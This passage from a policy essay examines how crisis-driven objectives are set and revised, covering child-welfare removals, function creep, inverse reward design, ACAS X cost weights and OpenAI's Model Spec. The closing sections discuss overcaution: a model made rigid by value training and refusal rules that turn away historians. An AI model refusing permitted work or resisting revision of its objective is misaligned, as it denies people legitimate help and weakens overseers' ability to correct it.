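Heath offers some evidence against one explanation, that newspapers give more space to deaths that reveal more about an agency's failings. None of the 60 surges in coverage came in a month when a local team was playing in a national final or when the area had a mass shooting, so a death's prominence depended partly on what else was in the news. Children also die of maltreatment often enough, about three a month in the average state, that one more death should barely change an agency's estimate of the risk. The public made hardly any more reports after a surge. The change was mainly in the agencies, which removed about 10% more children for each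 report they accepted for investigation.

This is the strongest evidence that a tragedy can itself lower a threshold, and that public attention matters more than new information. Whether the threshold falls or rises probably depends on which kind of error makes the news. Heath notes that police departments made fewer arrests after well-publicised killings by officers.

The evidence is less clear on whether the agencies' objective became narrower. Removals rose most among the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk and did not rise among the 40% with the lowest. Among children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, hospital stays mainly for injuries fell by 7.4%, or about one fewer stay for every six additional removals. So the agencies may have been removing too few children before. But the annual removal rate rose by about 13 per 10,000 Black children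 and 4 per 10,000 White children, and a gap remained when Heath compared children at similar predicted risk. Heath doesn't claim to know the right threshold for removal, because that depends on how much harm removal does.

Other research is mixed. In *The “logic” behind America’s massive child welfare surveillance state* (2026), the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, which campaigns against needless removals, cites a 13-year study of 3.4 million records. Deaths from maltreatment did not appear to fall when more children entered foster care or rise when fewer did. Heath also detected no change in deaths, but deaths are rare, and a policy could prevent many injuries without a visible change in deaths. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above and just below a cut-off for a default investigation. Those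 just above had fewer injuries over the next two months, and the investigation itself, rather than removal, seemed to be the cause. If that holds elsewhere, an agency could respond to a death by investigating more families without taking more children away.

Heath's study is about human judgement, and a model's threshold might change more slowly than an investigator's. The same comparison would be easier for software, because a supplier can record the exact threshold and the date of every change. Researchers would need those records both from agencies that had a tragedy and from agencies that did not.

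### Why an objective outlasts its crisis

Removals were still high at the end of Heath's two-year window. The increase lasted longer in New York City, where seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown died in January 2006 after the city's child protection agency had investigated her family and left her at home. Removals there rose from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006 and stayed almost twice as high as before for five years. New York may be unusual, since Heath's main analysis assumes that such effects level off within three years, and the results held up under other assumptions.

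Money is one likely reason such changes last. Within two weeks of Nixzmary's death, the mayor had announced $16 million for staff and training, and the agency went on to hire more staff and introduce a new system for managing performance. These measures are slow to reverse. An agency that has hired investigators will find work for them, and cutting their jobs would cause a dispute that the agency can avoid by keeping the threshold where it is.

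Fear of blame is another reason the narrowing can last. Suppose an average of three children a year die of maltreatment in a county, whatever threshold the agency uses. If an official restores the old threshold, there is still a 95% chance that at least one child will die in the next year. If that happens, newspapers will report that the official had relaxed the rules, and the official won't be able to prove that this made no difference. The families who stayed together because of the change won't know that it was the reason.

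A contract can preserve an objective while it runs, but a new contract can end a good objective. Flint's model lost its influence within two years. AECOM's team had no overlap with the previous managers, and its project manager didn't answer five emails from one of the model's designers. The parties returned to the model only under pressure from the state, which threatened to stop reimbursing the city, and from a group suing over the programme. So objectives in crisis-prompted systems don't always persist as the fifth premise describes. They last when somebody with power benefits from them or fears changing them.

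In the Netherlands, the bodies that could have changed the policy let it continue for years. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and the tax authority's chief legal adviser warned of serious problems in an internal memo the same year. Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court sided with the authority until October 2019, when it ruled that repayments had to be proportionate. The wider practice continued after the cabinet fell. NL Times reports that a state commission, created partly because of the affair, has urged the government to suspend its use of data-driven profiling to detect fraud and crime until there are safeguards.

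A system can also become less accurate if no one updates it. In Togo, when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the model had gained over choosing recipients by area. A government that kept using an emergency model out of habit could lose most of the benefit that justified it.

### Reuse and expiry

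Data collected for a narrow crisis objective are sometimes used for other purposes. In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a system that recorded which phones had been near each other, and promised to use the data only to trace COVID-19 contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations, and they had already done so in a murder case. After public objections, parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case.

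In a much worse case in June 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan turned bank depositors' phone health codes red without a medical reason. Several rural banks had frozen people's savings, and depositors were travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. A red code normally meant a risk of infection and barred people from trains and public places. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had done this to 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials.

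Both cases are function creep, because the system's official aim was still to control infection when someone used it for another purpose. The Singaporean police were investigating a crime against someone else, whereas the officials in Henan were protecting themselves from embarrassment. Neither group had to build anything new or win public acceptance for it, because the police already had data collected for the pandemic and the officials already had pandemic powers to confine people.

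Emergency powers can also end through an expiry date, though they may be renewed several times first. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, gave American investigators wider access to business records until a set date. The National Security Agency later used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the provision repeatedly, and the public learned of the bulk collection only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 but kept a narrower version, which the agency abandoned in 2019 after technical problems. Section 215's wider powers lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another renewal.

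## How to specify an objective after a disaster

Officials who write an objective in the weeks after a disaster can't foresee every situation it will have to cover, but they can make it easier for others to tell what they meant, what they forgot and who may change the objective.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its stated objective as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later meets lava. Nothing in her objective penalises lava, so a robot that takes the objective literally may drive straight into it. But the omission isn't evidence that lava is harmless, because Alice wasn't picturing lava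 and would have written the same objective whether or not she minded losing the robot.

Let w_stated be the weights that the designer wrote down, w* the weights that the designer really wants, and M the situation that the designer had in mind. Then Bayes' rule gives

P(w* | w_stated, M) ∝ P(w_stated | w*, M) × P(w*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

- P(w*) is the prior, or how plausible each set of true weights was before anyone read the objective.
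- P(w_stated | w*, M) is the chance that a designer with those true weights, picturing that situation, would have written that objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it proportional to exp(β*V*). Here *V* is how good the resulting behaviour in M would be by the true weights, and β is how competent the designer is.
- P(w* | w_stated, M) is how plausible each set of true weights is after reading the objective.

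Suppose the council with the barrier at the ford tells its system to minimise drownings and doesn't mention patients who take longer to reach hospital because of the barrier. The council may care only about drownings, or it may think a death from delay is just as bad and have forgotten to say so. Say the prior is 10% for the first possibility and 90% for the second. For simplicity, suppose also that the council had only two objectives to choose from, one that counts drownings and one that counts both kinds of death.

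On the night of the drowning, nobody on the far bank needed a hospital, so a system given either objective would have lowered the barrier and saved the driver. If the council was picturing that night, it was equally likely to write either objective, whatever it wanted. Its silence about patients is therefore no evidence of what it wanted, and the probabilities stay at 10% and 90%.

Now suppose the council had pictured a night on which lowering the barrier would certainly kill a patient and leaving it up would carry a 50% chance of a drowning. Here the two objectives lead to different actions. With β = 4, a council that cared only about drownings would write the drownings-only objective 88% of the time, and a council that cared about both would write it by mistake 12% of the time. The probability that the council really doesn't care about delays rises from 10% to 45%, because omitting a harm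 is much stronger evidence of indifference when the designers had considered that harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred the objective and then planned for the worst plausible weights avoided lava better than robots that took the objective literally, even when the designer had never built a lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when the objective was based on the output of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The others did worse because they had to infer the true objective from plans made on terrain the classifier had already sorted, which is harder than inferring it from the raw observations. A flood model whose only inputs are rainfall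 and gauge readings has a more basic problem, because those inputs can't show that an ambulance is on the wrong side of the river.

### When caution can also kill

The method needs a prior that gives some weight to the true objective, so it can't infer that delays matter if nobody considered that they could. It also needs a lot of computing, because the likelihood depends on every objective the designer might have written instead and on how the robot would have behaved under each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true objective, but a council may never have thought about how to compare a drowning with a late ambulance.

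A more serious difficulty after a disaster is that the 2017 model treats the designer's mistakes as random, while frightened officials all make mistakes in the same direction. The method can correct for what designers forgot, but not for whose interests they meant to protect. If the council really wants to avoid an inquiry, a perfect inference will recover that wish.

It is also unclear what a cautious system should do. Alice's robot can go round the lava, but a barrier has to be up or down. Suppose that on some night leaving it up carries a 4% chance of a drowning, and lowering it raises a patient's chance of dying by 10 percentage points. If only drownings matter, lowering it is better by 0.04 expected deaths. If both matter equally, leaving it up is better by 0.06. Planning for the worst case then depends on which position counts as normal:

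- If up is normal, lowering the barrier could do 0.06 worse, so the system leaves it up.
- If down is normal, raising the barrier could do 0.04 worse, so the system leaves it down.

The beliefs and the conditions that night are the same in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several reference points. One was the robot's starting position, which makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. Staying put is sensible for a robot in a field, but at the ford it just preserves whatever the council did last.

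Asking the designer is better than either kind of caution, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be essential. Nobody will answer during a flood in the middle of the night, so the system's owners need to ask before the first storm how many deaths from delay are as bad as one drowning.

### Why somebody must be able to revise it

Even a careful council can't ask every question in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Economists have long accepted that most contracts have such gaps, because people can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell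 and Hadfield argue that objectives have gaps for much the same reasons, and that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

If the parties expect to learn more, it is sometimes better to leave a term open and renegotiate it later, or let a third party settle it with better information. Three months after a drowning, a council has one death to go on, but by next summer it will have a year of gauge readings. It would do better to set the weights provisionally and say who will reconsider them than to treat them as final.

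Other gaps are strategic. One party to a contract may know about a missing term and keep quiet because raising it would cost them money. Similarly, a supplier that knows its flood model will close the road needlessly on 30 nights a year has little reason to say so before the council signs. The council can require the supplier to disclose expected false alarms as a condition of the sale.

A right to revise the objective is also of little use if the organisation can't exercise it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied commercial language models that organisations use for advice on decisions. Park compared one model before and after its developer trained it to follow certain values, and found that training made it much less likely to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason. Training also changed which stakeholders the model put first, rather than making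 it neutral between them. The organisation can rewrite its prompts but can't retrain the model. Some of that rigidity is deliberate and useful, because it stops people talking a model into dangerous advice. But a body that intends to reset the weights in its objective in a year should test whether the model allows this before buying it.

### Putting a price on alerts in the cockpit

Aviation has an unusually explicit example of a trade-off between the two errors. Collisions between aircraft over the Grand Canyon in 1956, San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 354 people in all. The last two convinced Congress to require an onboard warning system, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). The resulting Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb, descend or level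 off when another aircraft comes too close. It became mandatory in 1991 for passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats in American airspace, and *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) credits it with a dramatic fall in mid-air collisions.

TCAS follows a large set of hand-written rules, and most of its alerts are unnecessary. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of recorded alerts came during normal operations. The rules are also hard to change, and one recent version with only a few amendments took nearly six years. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot obeyed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS. Reversing the TCAS instruction to the other aircraft would have prevented the collision, but the system's logic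 didn't allow a reversal in that situation.

In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration began work on a successor, ACAS X. Its developers choose costs for each kind of event, and a computer works backwards from every possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected cost at each moment. Castle (2014), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, a presentation for the agency, lists these weights:

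| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | −1 |
| Alert | −0.01 |
| Reversing an alert | −0.01 |
| Strengthening an alert | −0.009 |
| Clear of conflict | +0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. By these weights, it is as bad as 100 alerts, so an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. A reversal must lower that chance by an additional percentage point, because reversals confuse pilots. If the rules at Überlingen had worked this way, a reversal would have been penalised but possible.

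Simulations suggest that the new method improves on TCAS for both errors. Near collisions occurred at 3.60% of the rate without any system when aircraft used TCAS, and at 1.48% when they used the version of ACAS X that Holland and colleagues tested. These figures include near collisions that the system causes by sending an aircraft the wrong way, which fell from 1.62% to 0.81%. ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts, and 28% fewer of the disruptive kind that make a pilot climb or descend. The gain varies by version. In Castle's figures, ACAS X issued alerts in 61% to 85% as many encounters as TCAS. These results come from people involved in the programme, though they tested both systems on identical encounters.

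Explicit costs did not produce a good system at the first attempt. The first three versions in the 2013 study issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive ones. The team had to raise the cost of alerts and add a new term for how far an instruction departed from what the pilot was already doing. An earlier version had issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the developers had left those approaches out of the model they used for optimisation. They found the omission because they also tested the system on situations outside that model.

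The developers adjusted the weights until the system behaved acceptably, and they required it to match or beat TCAS on every measure. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) likewise describes the weights as something to tune carefully for the right balance. They are not estimates of what lives are worth. Suppose that one near collision in ten became a real one and killed 150 people, at $10 million a life. A near collision would then cost $150 million on average, and the weights would put the cost of one alert at $1.5 million, which is far too much for a moment's distraction. The trade-off was honest because the developers measured both errors and published the results.

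The council at the ford has a harder task than the developers of ACAS X had. In the air, the same pilots and passengers bear both errors, whereas at the ford drivers bear one and patients bear the other. The developers also had recordings of more than 100,000 encounters and decades of experience with TCAS.

### A procedure for the council

The council can begin by listing everyone who gains or loses from the barrier and how each error would affect them. California's regulator did this for power shutoffs in 2009. One objection is that such a list never ends, and that the people missing from it are the least likely to complain. The council can stop when the remaining harms are too small to change any decision, and it should publish the list so that others, such as ambulance crews, can point out omissions.

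It should then state in numbers how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the earlier figures for the ford, 30 needless closures a year cause 0.06 deaths, or 0.002 per closure. If only deaths count, one drowning is as bad as 500 needless closures, and under the threshold formula, the barrier should be lowered when the chance of saving a driver is above about one in 500. Adding the annoyance of 200 drivers a night, valued at $20 each against $10 million for a life, moves the threshold only to about one in 420. The council can therefore focus on the harm to patients rather than the traffic delays.

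Officials may object that these numbers are guesses, which is a reason to use a range. If delays kill one patient in 25 or one in 100 instead of one in 50, a drowning equals 250 or 1,000 closures, and on many nights the decision will be the same across that range. Officials may also object that no politician wants to be quoted equating a drowning with 500 closures. That is true, and it will put some councils off. But any threshold implies a ratio, so a council that refuses to state one still chooses one when it sets the threshold. Paté-Cornell adds that the owner must be able to find the attitude to risk inside the system and change it.

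Before settling the ratio, somebody should write the report that an inquiry would produce if a false alarm killed a patient. The writer should include a name, a date and what the council knew about the other road to the hospital. This is meant to make the second error as easy to picture as the first. It could also backfire by replacing one vivid story with another, so that the threshold depends on which story is better written. The writer should therefore also state how often such a death would happen, which is about once in 17 years at the ford. It is uncertain whether a made-up case can offset a real one, but the exercise takes only an afternoon.

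An inquiry would blame the council, so someone else should set the weights. Residents did so in Taggart and Wilke's example, and a regulator rejected San Diego's first shutoff plan. But outsiders have fears and interests too. The Texas legislature was outside Kerr County's government and still chose sirens within two months. A vote would be no better if the forty households across the river were 4% of the town, because they could easily be outvoted. One remedy is to ask people to choose as though they didn't know which side of the river they lived on, and to let the households on the far side appeal.

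Another problem arises when one group chooses how much risk to accept and another is blamed for the harm. Paté-Cornell imagines a driverless car with a knob that lets passengers set the level of risk, and points out that someone would have to answer for a crash that happened with the knob set high. If residents choose the weights but the council remains liable for every drowning, the council will try to avoid following them. A law could protect officials who follow weights set by an independent body, provided they remain liable for carelessness, such as leaving a gauge broken.

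From the first day, the council should measure the harms that the objective leaves out. Deaths are too rare to be useful, since at 0.06 a year the council would probably see none in a decade. It could instead have the ambulance service record every journey that the barrier lengthens, and by how much. This adds paperwork and creates another proxy, which the council may start to manage for its own sake. A clerk might persuade crews to log fewer delays, for example, which is a good reason to let the ambulance service keep the records.

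The weights should also have an expiry date, after which the council must adopt them again or change them. Legislatures can still renew expiring powers out of habit, as Congress did for years with Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and an official who lets a strict threshold lapse may get the blame for the next drowning. Only the weights should expire, while the barrier stays in use, so that nobody has to vote to leave the ford unprotected. The council also needs to decide in advance what happens if it fails to act. If the threshold automatically returns to the residents' figure, it is harder for the council to extend the current one by neglect.

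Most of this work is best done before any crisis. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends that governments prepare AI agreements in advance, with a fixed scope and function and modules they can adapt to the event. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. A full draft existed years before the politics allowed governments to adopt it. Chatham House also recommends that emergency powers start automatically under predefined conditions and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny.

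Preparation also has weaknesses. People design for the disaster they can imagine, and officials who already have an emergency power are tempted to look for an emergency that justifies using it. California's utilities had a sound rule a decade before 2019 and largely ignored it. A prepared design is useful mainly if, on the day officials adopt it, somebody checks that they are following it.

### Whether the procedure costs lives

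The strongest objection to this procedure is that people may die while a committee discusses ratios. After its flood, the old town expected about 0.14 floods a year. If each flood would drown one driver, waiting three months for a barrier adds 0.035 expected deaths. If the procedure then halves needless closures without missing any more floods, it prevents 0.03 deaths a year and makes up for the delay in about 14 months. If the danger were ten times as high, making up for the delay would take nearly 12 years, and the council should act first and deliberate afterwards.

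Officials can often protect people immediately and still take time to set the objective. They can post someone at the ford on wet nights while residents discuss the objective's weights, or lower the barrier under temporary rules that lapse in six months. TCAS kept protecting aircraft during the fifteen months that the 2013 team spent tuning its replacement. Temporary rules tend to become permanent, so the end date matters most for measures that officials adopt in a hurry.

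A law that is passed quickly may also not protect people quickly. A year after the flood, Kerr County's officials were still working out when to sound their sirens. Several steps in the procedure would have fitted easily into that year.

### General values beside rules for particular incidents

A company that runs a chatbot can't consult the public about each new danger, so it needs general principles as well as rules written after incidents. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is an example. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, describes how the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It says models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't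 address. Inverse reward design similarly treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants.

The Spec also limits how far a model may go in inferring what someone wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model should point out any consequence the person has overlooked, or ask, and leave the decision to them. The new version also tells models to support correction and shutdown and to report disagreements openly, so that people can still revise the objective.

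The five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec bring omitted harms into the objective. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected, who may not be users. The Spec therefore starts to list the harms that count, but it doesn't weight them against each other. Mowshowitz points out that the values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

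Third parties could be less secure now that users can override the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that this change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do, and the firmest limits are unchanged. Still, side effects often fall on people outside the conversation, who have no say when a user waives the principle.

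*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The next day, OpenAI announced a much blunter restriction on details of past mass attacks, which applies whatever the user's reason for asking. A rule like this has advantages over a list of values, because staff can test whether the model obeys it and a determined user can't argue it away. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so leaving the matter to their judgement would be risky.

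But the rule accounts for only one kind of error. Turning away a historian who wants to understand an attack would conflict with the value of human agency. OpenAI could keep the rule and use the values to review it, by giving it an end date, counting the historians and survivors it turns away, and publishing the reasons for any renewal. The company has asked the public where they disagree with the Spec's balance, but OpenAI still makes the decision. Its own exposure is relevant to that decision, since OpenAI (2025) listed "protecting it from legal and reputational harm" among the goals of the previous October's Spec. Stating this goal openly is better than hiding it, and a company that loses its right to operate can't help anyone. But the goal is also a good reason for someone without that exposure to review the rules OpenAI writes after a lawsuit.
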